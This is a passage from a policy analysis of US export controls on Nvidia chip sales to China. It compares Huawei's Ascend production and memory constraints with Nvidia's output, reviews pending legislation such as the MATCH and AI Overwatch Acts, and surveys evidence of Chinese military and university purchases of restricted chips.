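Supporters of the sales want Chinese developers to stay on Nvidia's software. Most AI programs run on CUDA, a set of programming tools and ready-made routines that Nvidia has tuned for its own chips since 2007. A developer who switches to Huawei's chips must adapt the code, check that it gives the same results and make it fast again. While Chinese engineers work with CUDA, fewer people are writing and fixing software for Huawei. Kessler made a version of this argument in a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, saying that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

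Huang makes a second argument, that selling to China denies Huawei customers and revenue. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, compares the controls to a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He sees the same thing beginning in AI, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

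The satellite case does show that controls can create competitors, but those competitors could buy whatever else they needed, while Huawei relies on chip factories that cannot buy the best equipment. Chinese companies that make chipmaking tools may be a closer match, since they also gained customers when foreign suppliers withdrew.

Townhall adds that foreign sales pay for American research. That argument is weak at present, because licensed sales to China were a tiny part of Nvidia's sales in a quarter when it made a profit of $65.3 billion. The Chinese market, which Huang estimates at $50 billion a year, would be worth about 11 percent of Nvidia's current revenue. That is enough to matter to shareholders, but Nvidia would hardly have to cut its research without it.

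Opponents answer that computing power is what Chinese AI lacks most, and that the H200 supplies it. According to McGuire, DeepSeek said in December 2025 that computing power was its biggest constraint. Opponents also doubt that China would stay dependent on Nvidia. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, argued in July that even limited sales help give Beijing time to move more fully to Chinese chips. On this view, China would use Nvidia's products only until it no longer needed them, and would fall less far behind in the meantime.

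### Three million H200s against Chinese output

In December 2025, before BIS had written its conditions, McGuire estimated that if Nvidia sent China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make for itself in any single year before 2028 or 2029.

McGuire gives Huawei's Ascend 910C about 80 percent of the H200's peak TPP. The Ascend 950, which Huawei planned for 2026, has about half, based on its announced speed. In his most generous scenario for China, Huawei makes a million of each in 2026, equivalent by peak TPP to 1.3 million H200s. In 2027 it makes four million Ascend 950s, equivalent to about 2 million H200s. Three million H200s would exceed either year's output. His more likely scenario halves all of Huawei's numbers.

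| Supply | Chips | Approximate value in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire's exports for 2026 | 3 million H200s | 3 million |
| Huawei in 2026, generous | 2 million Ascends | 1.3 million |
| Huawei in 2026, more likely | 1 million Ascends | 650,000 |
| Approved by BIS by May 2026 | 879,868 from Nvidia and AMD | At least 950,000 |
| Reported in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 H200s | 600,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales, August to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 65,000 to 100,000 |

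Peak speeds probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed only 60 percent as well as an H100, which calculates as fast as an H200.

McGuire also calculated that if Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally and each put its 750,000 in one data centre, each data centre would be nearly three times as large as xAI's Colossus, the largest when he was writing.

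The arithmetic is correct, but exports of three million chips were unlikely. Under the volume cap, Nvidia could send that many only if Americans had bought six million H200s. McGuire's own figures imply that Nvidia made roughly three million Hopper chips of all kinds worldwide in 2024 and 2025. Even if every one had been an H200 for an American customer, the cap would have been about 1.5 million. At $25,000 each, three million chips would also have cost $75 billion, 50% more than Huang's estimate of the entire Chinese market. However, sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips in six months, so McGuire hadn't exaggerated how many they hoped to sell.

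A smaller number could still matter a great deal. The licences BIS had granted by May were worth more than Huawei's entire 2026 output in McGuire's more likely scenario. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, Beijing could add the equivalent of nearly a year of that output by letting them into the mainland.

### What Beijing's refusal did to the predictions

Beijing seems to have understood how short of chips China was and accepted some of the shortage to protect its own chipmakers. McGuire had thought that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win approval for better chips. The only other explanation he considered was that Beijing didn't realise how severe the shortage was. If he was right about the tactic, Beijing should have taken the H200 eagerly once it was on offer, but it admitted none for months and then only a few. It could still be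 holding out for Blackwells, which Nvidia had also asked to sell, but keeping up that bluff for a year while prices tripled would be expensive. Ignorance doesn't fit well either, because officials released H200s for training, the use for which Chinese companies needed them most.

His larger forecast, that mass exports would help Chinese developers catch up, remains untested because those exports didn't happen, but the evidence of demand supports his premise that Chinese companies lack computing power.

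Supporters of the sales made worse predictions. They expected Chinese companies to buy American chips if Washington let them, which would keep money from Huawei. The companies were willing to buy, but Beijing kept the chips out. By mid-January, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had remarked that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). Beijing's refusal also weakens Townhall's argument from Huawei's sales figures. Huawei's gains in the first half of 2026 came while Washington was allowing H200 sales and Beijing was blocking them, so American restrictions can't be the whole explanation.

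The refusal doesn't disprove the software argument, however. Chinese companies still ordered millions of Nvidia's weaker cards and paid triple for smuggled servers, presumably in part because their programs run on CUDA. But Washington has not been able to decide how dependent China would be. FDD's prediction has been the closest so far, as Beijing is using a limited number of Nvidia chips for the hardest work while moving the rest of the work to Chinese chips. Whether that move succeeds depends on how many good chips Huawei can make.

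Licensing also lets Beijing adjust its H200 imports to suit its needs, as long as BIS keeps approving sales. China can admit more chips when it falls behind and fewer when Huawei catches up. Washington can stop the sales by revoking licences, but it can't get back chips that have already arrived.

### The AI Overwatch Act and the defence bill

Congress began trying to limit the sales within two weeks of Trump's announcement. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on December 19, 2025. The bill would have required the administration to notify Congress before licensing the sale of any chip at least as capable as the H20 to an adversary, much as it does for large arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that Congress would then have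 had 30 days to block the licence with a joint resolution.

This power is weaker than it sounds because a president can veto a joint resolution, and one who had just approved a sale presumably would. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override any of them. The main effect of Mast's bill might have been publicity, since Congress would have learned about the 879,868 approvals before BIS granted them.

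The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, despite opposition from inside the White House, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By July lawmakers were moving to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets military policy, along with the Chip Security Act on locating chips and the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. China objected, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

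By November, the Senate's draft included all three measures, but the House had passed a defence bill with nothing comparable. Then the Nvidia scandal broke, and Democrats won control of the next Congress. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker in January, promised to fight for the measures. The White House hadn't endorsed them, but Mast said the White House had added clauses to the Overwatch Act on Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

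The Overwatch Act has changed considerably since Mast introduced it. As Eastland described it on December 4, it would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling Blackwell-quality chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Standard says it would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, but it isn't clear how much of the original 30-day procedure survives.

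A ban on Blackwell sales to China would not affect H200 sales. Trump already says he opposes selling Blackwells there, which may be why the White House was willing to help draft the ban. It would still prevent him from trading Blackwells for something else in talks with Xi. If the ban took effect at the end of 2026 and Congress didn't extend it, it could lapse in mid-2028, before his term ends.

The MATCH Act targets the machines China needs to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to bring their rules into line with America's. If talks failed, the administration would have to extend American controls to sales by those countries' companies. An earlier version would have banned ASML and others from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the current one would let them do so with American permission. ASML expects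 about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Dutch government has reason to resist. If the act works, Huawei would find it harder to make replacements for Nvidia's chips, which would weaken the argument that refusing to sell those chips to China merely helps Huawei.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything the defence bill contains, because he wants more military spending and money for the war with Iran. On December 3 Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65 percent. News then broke that Senator Tim Scott had given the last consent the negotiators needed, which should raise the odds. As of December 4, both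 chambers still had to vote on the final text, and Trump had to sign it.

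## How much AI computing power can China make for itself?

Beijing can turn Nvidia's chips away only to the extent that Chinese factories can replace them. Huawei, the largest designer of Chinese AI chips, trails Nvidia in both the number of chips it produces and their speed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Huawei chip has about 0.6 times the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 times. Huawei's output would therefore equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

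### Huawei's chips beside Nvidia's

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. Huawei still makes the 910C, its best chip of 2025.

| Chip | On sale from | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 12,700 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 |
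| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | About 140,000 | 288 | 22 |

By rated specifications, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950, which is slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei designed one version of the 950, the 950PR, to process users' prompts, which is limited mainly by arithmetic speed, and another, the 950DT, to generate the answers, which requires fast memory.

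Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but the two chips provide the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese chips are therefore most competitive at running finished models, which depends more on memory speed than training does.

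Huawei plans to double its chips' speed in each of the next two generations. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would come close to the speed of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Nvidia's Rubin is already about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950. McGuire calculated nearly the same ratio for 2027 from the two companies' published plans.

### Old machines and small dies

Huawei relies on SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading contract chipmaker, to make the chips it designs. SMIC can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it uses the previous generation, which prints with deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light. DUV light has a much longer wavelength, so it can't print the finest patterns in one exposure. SMIC therefore splits a pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. Each extra exposure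 takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the last.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead through 2030.

About 40 percent of SMIC's advanced chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent, according to industry insiders cited in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes earlier estimates of between 5 and 20 percent for Ascend chips. SMIC may have improved since then, but the estimates may also differ because they refer to dies of different sizes.

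A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin it. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work.

Huawei's 910C chip has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its 950 has two of about 400. In Epoch AI's example, about 18 percent of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35 percent of the smaller ones. The smaller dies would therefore give Huawei roughly twice as much working silicon from each wafer (the disc on which a factory prints its dies), which probably explains why it accepted a slower chip.

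In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls on chipmaking equipment with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. BIS claimed authority over more foreign-made machines, including some that merely contain chips made with American technology. BIS said it aimed to impair China's ability to make advanced chips.

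The United States routinely exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from the rule because their governments have their own controls, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). But those governments often match new American restrictions months later or not at all, and Chinese factories use the delay to stock up.

Restricted companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened to retaliate, according to Feith's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *AI and the American Dream* (2026).

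SMIC has therefore kept expanding. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Ascends, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. So far, the equipment controls have limited the quality of SMIC's chips more than the quantity.

### The dies from TSMC

Many of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 contained dies made by TSMC in Taiwan, although American rules had barred TSMC from making Huawei's chips since 2020. According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around the ban in 2024 by buying about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Sophgo, which designs its own chips, has denied doing business with Huawei.

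A contract factory makes whatever design its customer submits, so TSMC could make the dies without knowing that they were for Huawei. Huawei then had to add memory and package the dies as finished chips. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Each 910C uses two, so there were enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs, before any losses in packaging. According to IFP, every Ascend chip that investigators were known to have taken apart by October 2025 contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

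The Bureau of Industry and Security had already told factories to be suspicious of Chinese orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) explained why this wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer transistors exceeded the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. The factory might not find out, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the design.

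Under the foundry rule, a chip is therefore presumed to need a licence based on its manufacturing process, which the manufacturer always knows. BIS also put 16 more organisations on the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore.

A determined Chinese buyer may still be able to get chips made abroad. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to have processors and network chips made at TSMC. In June 2026 Feith warned senators of a possible loophole that let Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung, but gave no example of its use.

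### The shortage of memory

Memory has limited Huawei's output more than processor dies have. In the same December 2024 rule, BIS began requiring licences for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. The rule took effect on December 2, but exporters had until December 31 to comply with the HBM controls.

Samsung sent China 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who estimate China's total stockpile at about 13 million. Huawei's 910C chip needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. The delay gave Huawei much of the memory it would use over the next two years.

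Patel and colleagues expected the memory stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. They expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips even in a good year, and most likely only 250,000 to 300,000, down from 805,000 in 2025.

That forecast now looks wrong, since Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's breakdown for the year suggests how Huawei did it:

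| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei designed half its chip output to use slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's.

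Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. It treated unexplained revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of smuggled memory and assumed a price of $15 a gigabyte. But the smuggled memory in this estimate accounts for only about one chip in twenty.

The controls on memory-making equipment have slowed CXMT less than they might have. CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected BIS to add it to the Entity List, but BIS still had not done so in September 2025. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

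### Packaging, networks and software

A packaging plant mounts processor dies and memory side by side on a base of dense wiring, and it may lose every part in a package to one bad connection. Packaging will matter more as Huawei tries to improve its chips. Huawei plans to make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's next process will fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

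Packaging is one of China's strengths, because foreign chip companies have outsourced this work to Chinese firms for decades. The US government also has not put export controls on many of the tools needed for it. The foundry rule restricts packaging only indirectly, by making foreign chip manufacturers careful about which packaging companies they trust.

Huawei also tries to compensate for weak chips by connecting more of them. A system due in late 2026 links 8,192 chips, and one planned for late 2027 links 15,488, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's 8,192-chip system must share narrower connections. That system's performance will depend on whether engineers can keep most traffic between nearby chips, and Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show whether they can.

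Software is important, and Huawei's is immature. Huawei released CANN, its equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, in 2018, eleven years after CUDA came out. Chinese developers who have to use Ascend chips will find faults and help Huawei fix them, so the gap may narrow. Huawei has also designed the Ascend 950 to run code written in the same style as CUDA code. For now, comparing peak speeds probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform against Nvidia's, because Nvidia's software uses more of a chip's capacity.

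### Comparing the estimates

| Source | Huawei's output in 2026 | Share | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Adds up the chips that each source of memory could support |
| IFP, October 2025 | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1 to 2% of all US companies' | Collects analysts' forecasts |
| McGuire, December 2025 | 1 million to 2 million chips | Under 3% to about 4% of Nvidia's | Multiplies assumed volumes by planned chip speeds |
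| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000 to 300,000 of the 910C | Not given | Divides expected Chinese HBM by the stacks each chip needs |

A B300 has about three and a half times the TPP of an H100, so IFP's range is roughly 220,000 to 560,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is higher mainly because it was made later and includes the 950PR. Without those 750,000 chips, its total would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, within IFP's range.

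The sources' agreement is less reassuring than it looks because they share much of their evidence. The low end of IFP's range comes from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI also uses SemiAnalysis's figures for memory production. In its broader data on chip sales, Epoch AI takes Huawei's volumes from outside analysts.

Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million chips, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. To do that, it would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half of the year, over 60 percent more than in the first. That is possible, since Huawei had scheduled full-scale shipments of the 950PR for the second half. Even if Huawei ships twice as many chips as Epoch AI expects, its output will be under 8 percent of Nvidia's.

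### The path to 2031

Assuming that Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI forecasts that it will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But it expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

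Smuggling wouldn't close that gap. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese factories, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Epoch AI considers an optimistic case for 2030 in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. But that would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, and enough to train many large models.

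Huawei hopes to get past SMIC's limits by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It plans to first use this in an Ascend chip in 2030, and by 2031 to match the transistor density of a process far more advanced than SMIC's. A stacked pair works only if both dies work, which is more likely with the small phone chips on which Huawei is practising. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's earlier example, about half of stacked pairs of phone dies would work, but only about 1 percent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

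### How Huawei can lead China's market

Market reports can make Huawei look much stronger than these estimates do. Huawei shipped 812,000 AI chips in 2025, about half of the Chinese suppliers' total. Together, the Chinese suppliers had 41 percent of the country's AI server market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*. Nvidia had 55 percent, down from the 95 percent it claimed for 2022. The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports that Morgan Stanley projected Huawei would take 62 percent of China's domestic market in 2026, followed by the chip designer Cambricon with 14 percent.

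These figures are compatible with Epoch AI's, because Huawei has a large share of a small market. If Huawei's 62 percent were a share of computing power, the whole market would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or about 6 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, roughly what Nvidia took in every nine or ten days in its October quarter.

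Comparisons with Nvidia's H20 can also mislead, because Nvidia removed most of that chip's arithmetic capacity to meet American rules on sales to China. Morgan Stanley found that the Ascend 950 and Cambricon's latest chip generated text 50 to 150 percent faster than the H20, which makes them useful for running chatbots.

### Training models and running them

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, according to Epoch AI. It went back to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its later V4 model so that engineers could adapt the software, and that it now uses Ascends to serve its users, though this doesn't mean it trained V4 on them.

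Training on Chinese chips is possible. Huawei has reported training its Pangu large language models on thousands of its Ascend chips. But Huawei designed the chips, wrote their software and employs the engineers who know them best, so its success is weak evidence of how easily another developer could do the same.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained mainly on Nvidia's chips, and that ByteDance had trained its Seed models in an American cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese officials have since dropped a demand that companies use domestic chips for training, because those chips weren't a good enough alternative.

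### Did the controls create Huawei's business?

Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency in chips is much older than the US controls, though critics often say that Washington created its own competitor by shutting Nvidia out. The Next Web, for example, argues that the controls accelerated a redesign of China's chip industry. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, had already put information technology, including chips, first among ten industries in which China should rely less on foreigners. Huawei had launched its Ascend line, made by TSMC, by 2018, four years before the AI chip controls.

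The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and cut off its supply of chips from TSMC in 2020. After that, Huawei needed a Chinese factory to make its chips, whether or not Nvidia could sell in China. These measures were also export controls, so critics can fairly say that American policy pushed Huawei towards SMIC, but this began before the 2022 rule.

Feith argues that China would have pursued its own AI chips even without export controls, because it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. That is a good reason to doubt that selling China more Nvidia chips would end its effort to make its own. But we can't infer from it how fast Huawei would have grown if its customers could still have bought whatever chips they preferred.

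Huawei's growth sped up after 2022. Patel and colleagues estimate that it made 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, and output has roughly tripled since then if Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is right. Developers who could once ignore CANN, Huawei's software for these chips, now have to learn it, and DeepSeek spent months rewriting its code for it. Nvidia's lost sales may have helped Huawei most by bringing it engineers' time and bug reports, which are hard to buy. Beijing also contributed to those lost sales by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20 and limiting imports of the H200.

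However, Huawei can't immediately make more chips when it gains customers. It couldn't meet demand for the 950PR, and the chip's price reportedly rose by about 20 percent. When a company that can't buy from Nvidia turns to Huawei, it mostly takes chips that another Chinese company would have bought, though the higher price gives Huawei more money to invest. Huawei's expected $12 billion is also only about a quarter of the $50 billion a year that Huang thought Nvidia could earn in China.

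The chip controls gave Huawei more willing customers, but the controls on memory and equipment kept it from supplying them all. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have produced over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the processor dies China could make. They underestimated how many Huawei would make without that memory, so the true effect of the memory controls is probably smaller than their figures imply.

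### The MATCH Act

Senators Pete Ricketts, Andy Kim and others introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the gap between American and allied equipment controls. The Senate proposal would give allies 150 days to match the American restrictions, and Washington could extend this by up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

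The main target is the DUV immersion machine, which prints through a thin film of water. The Netherlands already restricts the best models, but Chinese factories can still buy older ones that are good enough to make Ascends. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, estimates that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of them.

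In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Brown describes a model of what China could produce with those machines if it learned to make all the other necessary equipment. If it used every machine it already has only for AI chips, it could reach only about a tenth of American production through 2035. If it kept importing 90 machines a year, in some scenarios it could nearly match American production within about ten years. Brown doesn't claim that this is likely, as China would have to master the other tools and favour AI over other chips, and American growth would have to slow. He has stronger evidence for the limit on what China could produce without importing more machines. That limit assumes China can't soon make its own, which he expects to take until the 2030s.

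Opponents think the bill would bring that date forward. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China has already risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. A pseudonymous industry veteran cited in the Hindustan Times article says that if ASML could no longer service its machines in China, they would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company with ambitions in lithography, which could take them apart and extract their data. A ban would also hurt makers of cars and household electronics, according to the article, because China produces about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips with similar tools.

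ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales to China, and Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of raw materials, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on November 25 that his government was focused on stopping the MATCH Act. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters.

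Congressional leaders have nevertheless agreed to include a version in the defence bill, with softer terms on maintenance. If it becomes law, it will probably have little effect on Huawei's output in 2026 or 2027. Chinese factories already have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, and Huawei is currently shorter of memory than of processor dies. The effect would come later, as SMIC and CXMT tried to expand, because CXMT, which makes memory, also needs lithography machines.

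## Do the controls keep AI chips from the Chinese military?

When BIS introduced the controls, it warned that China's armed forces would use advanced chips to plan operations and design weapons. Since then, Chinese military units and the universities that work for them have kept ordering Nvidia chips, often in public notices, and several universities have bought them. The known orders are small, but many military projects need only a few chips.

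### Why the rules cover civilian companies

Washington applied the controls to all of China, rather than only to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its known suppliers, because military-civil fusion blurs the line between civilian and military buyers. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET report by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), says that China's state arms companies have struggled to develop the AI that the PLA wants. The PLA therefore advertises for help from commercial firms, including many that have never worked for it.

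An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, looked at who wins this work. It covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024 for AI-related contracts won by 1,560 organisations, according to Army Recognition's *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*. State-owned companies and defence institutes took eleven of the top fifteen places, but the study found that newer commercial suppliers won 764 contracts, more than either group. Some universities without well-documented defence links also won contracts.

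A seller that checked buyers against a list of military companies would miss many of these suppliers, since a firm can win its first army contract after it has bought the chips. A licence requirement for all of China doesn't rely on the seller to predict this, but it stops far more civilian sales than military ones. The US government has partly returned to judging buyers individually, and now licenses H200s for customers who promise not to serve the military.

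### What the army has asked for

China's military publishes many of its purchases as tenders, which invite companies to bid. American chips were common in these records before the 2022 controls. CSET's *Silicon Twist* examined 66,000 purchase records from military units and state arms companies in 2020 and found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs.

The largest study since then is *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. It analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which more than 540 named an AI chip by model. The A100 appeared in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These counts include records from before each chip came under control, so they aren't counts of violations. But the army kept seeking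 all four chips after they were controlled, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). The largest buyer was the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare and reconnaissance.

In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to study electromagnetic and infrared modelling with the help of Chinese language models, according to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The paper also reports hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. WireScreen found that PLA units often wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the paperwork would show a domestic purchase.

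### What the universities have bought

University notices can be stronger evidence than tenders, because some record completed purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that buyers often hid the chips inside large orders for many different products.

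Several purchases involve the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do military research. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which works on missiles and military aircraft, has been on the Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s from a local supplier for 874,700 yuan (over $120,000), according to Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*. AFP's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* describes a notice for two more in September.

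In March 2026, Baptista reported for Reuters that two other members of the group had bought Supermicro servers containing A100s, with four of the chips going to Beihang University and eight to Harbin Institute of Technology. He couldn't establish where the servers had come from.

A buyer's military ties don't show how it will use a chip. Northwestern Polytechnical, for example, bought the October pair for its management school. Its cybersecurity school is a more worrying customer. In January the school signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each for adapting AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips*.

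### What a tender doesn't prove

A tender shows that a unit wants chips, but there may be no bidder, or the winner may fail to deliver. The New York Times notes that WireScreen's records include suppliers' agreements to deliver but don't document final delivery. John Costello, who wrote the study, overstated the evidence when he told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

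Patents are better evidence of use. In 2025 Reuters found 35 patent applications from the previous two years in which academics at the Seven Sons and the army's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) cited A100s, but it couldn't determine whether those chips had reached China before the ban.

Public records also leave out classified purchases, so the army may have more than they show. Probasco and colleagues reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 and found none for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the army was experimenting.

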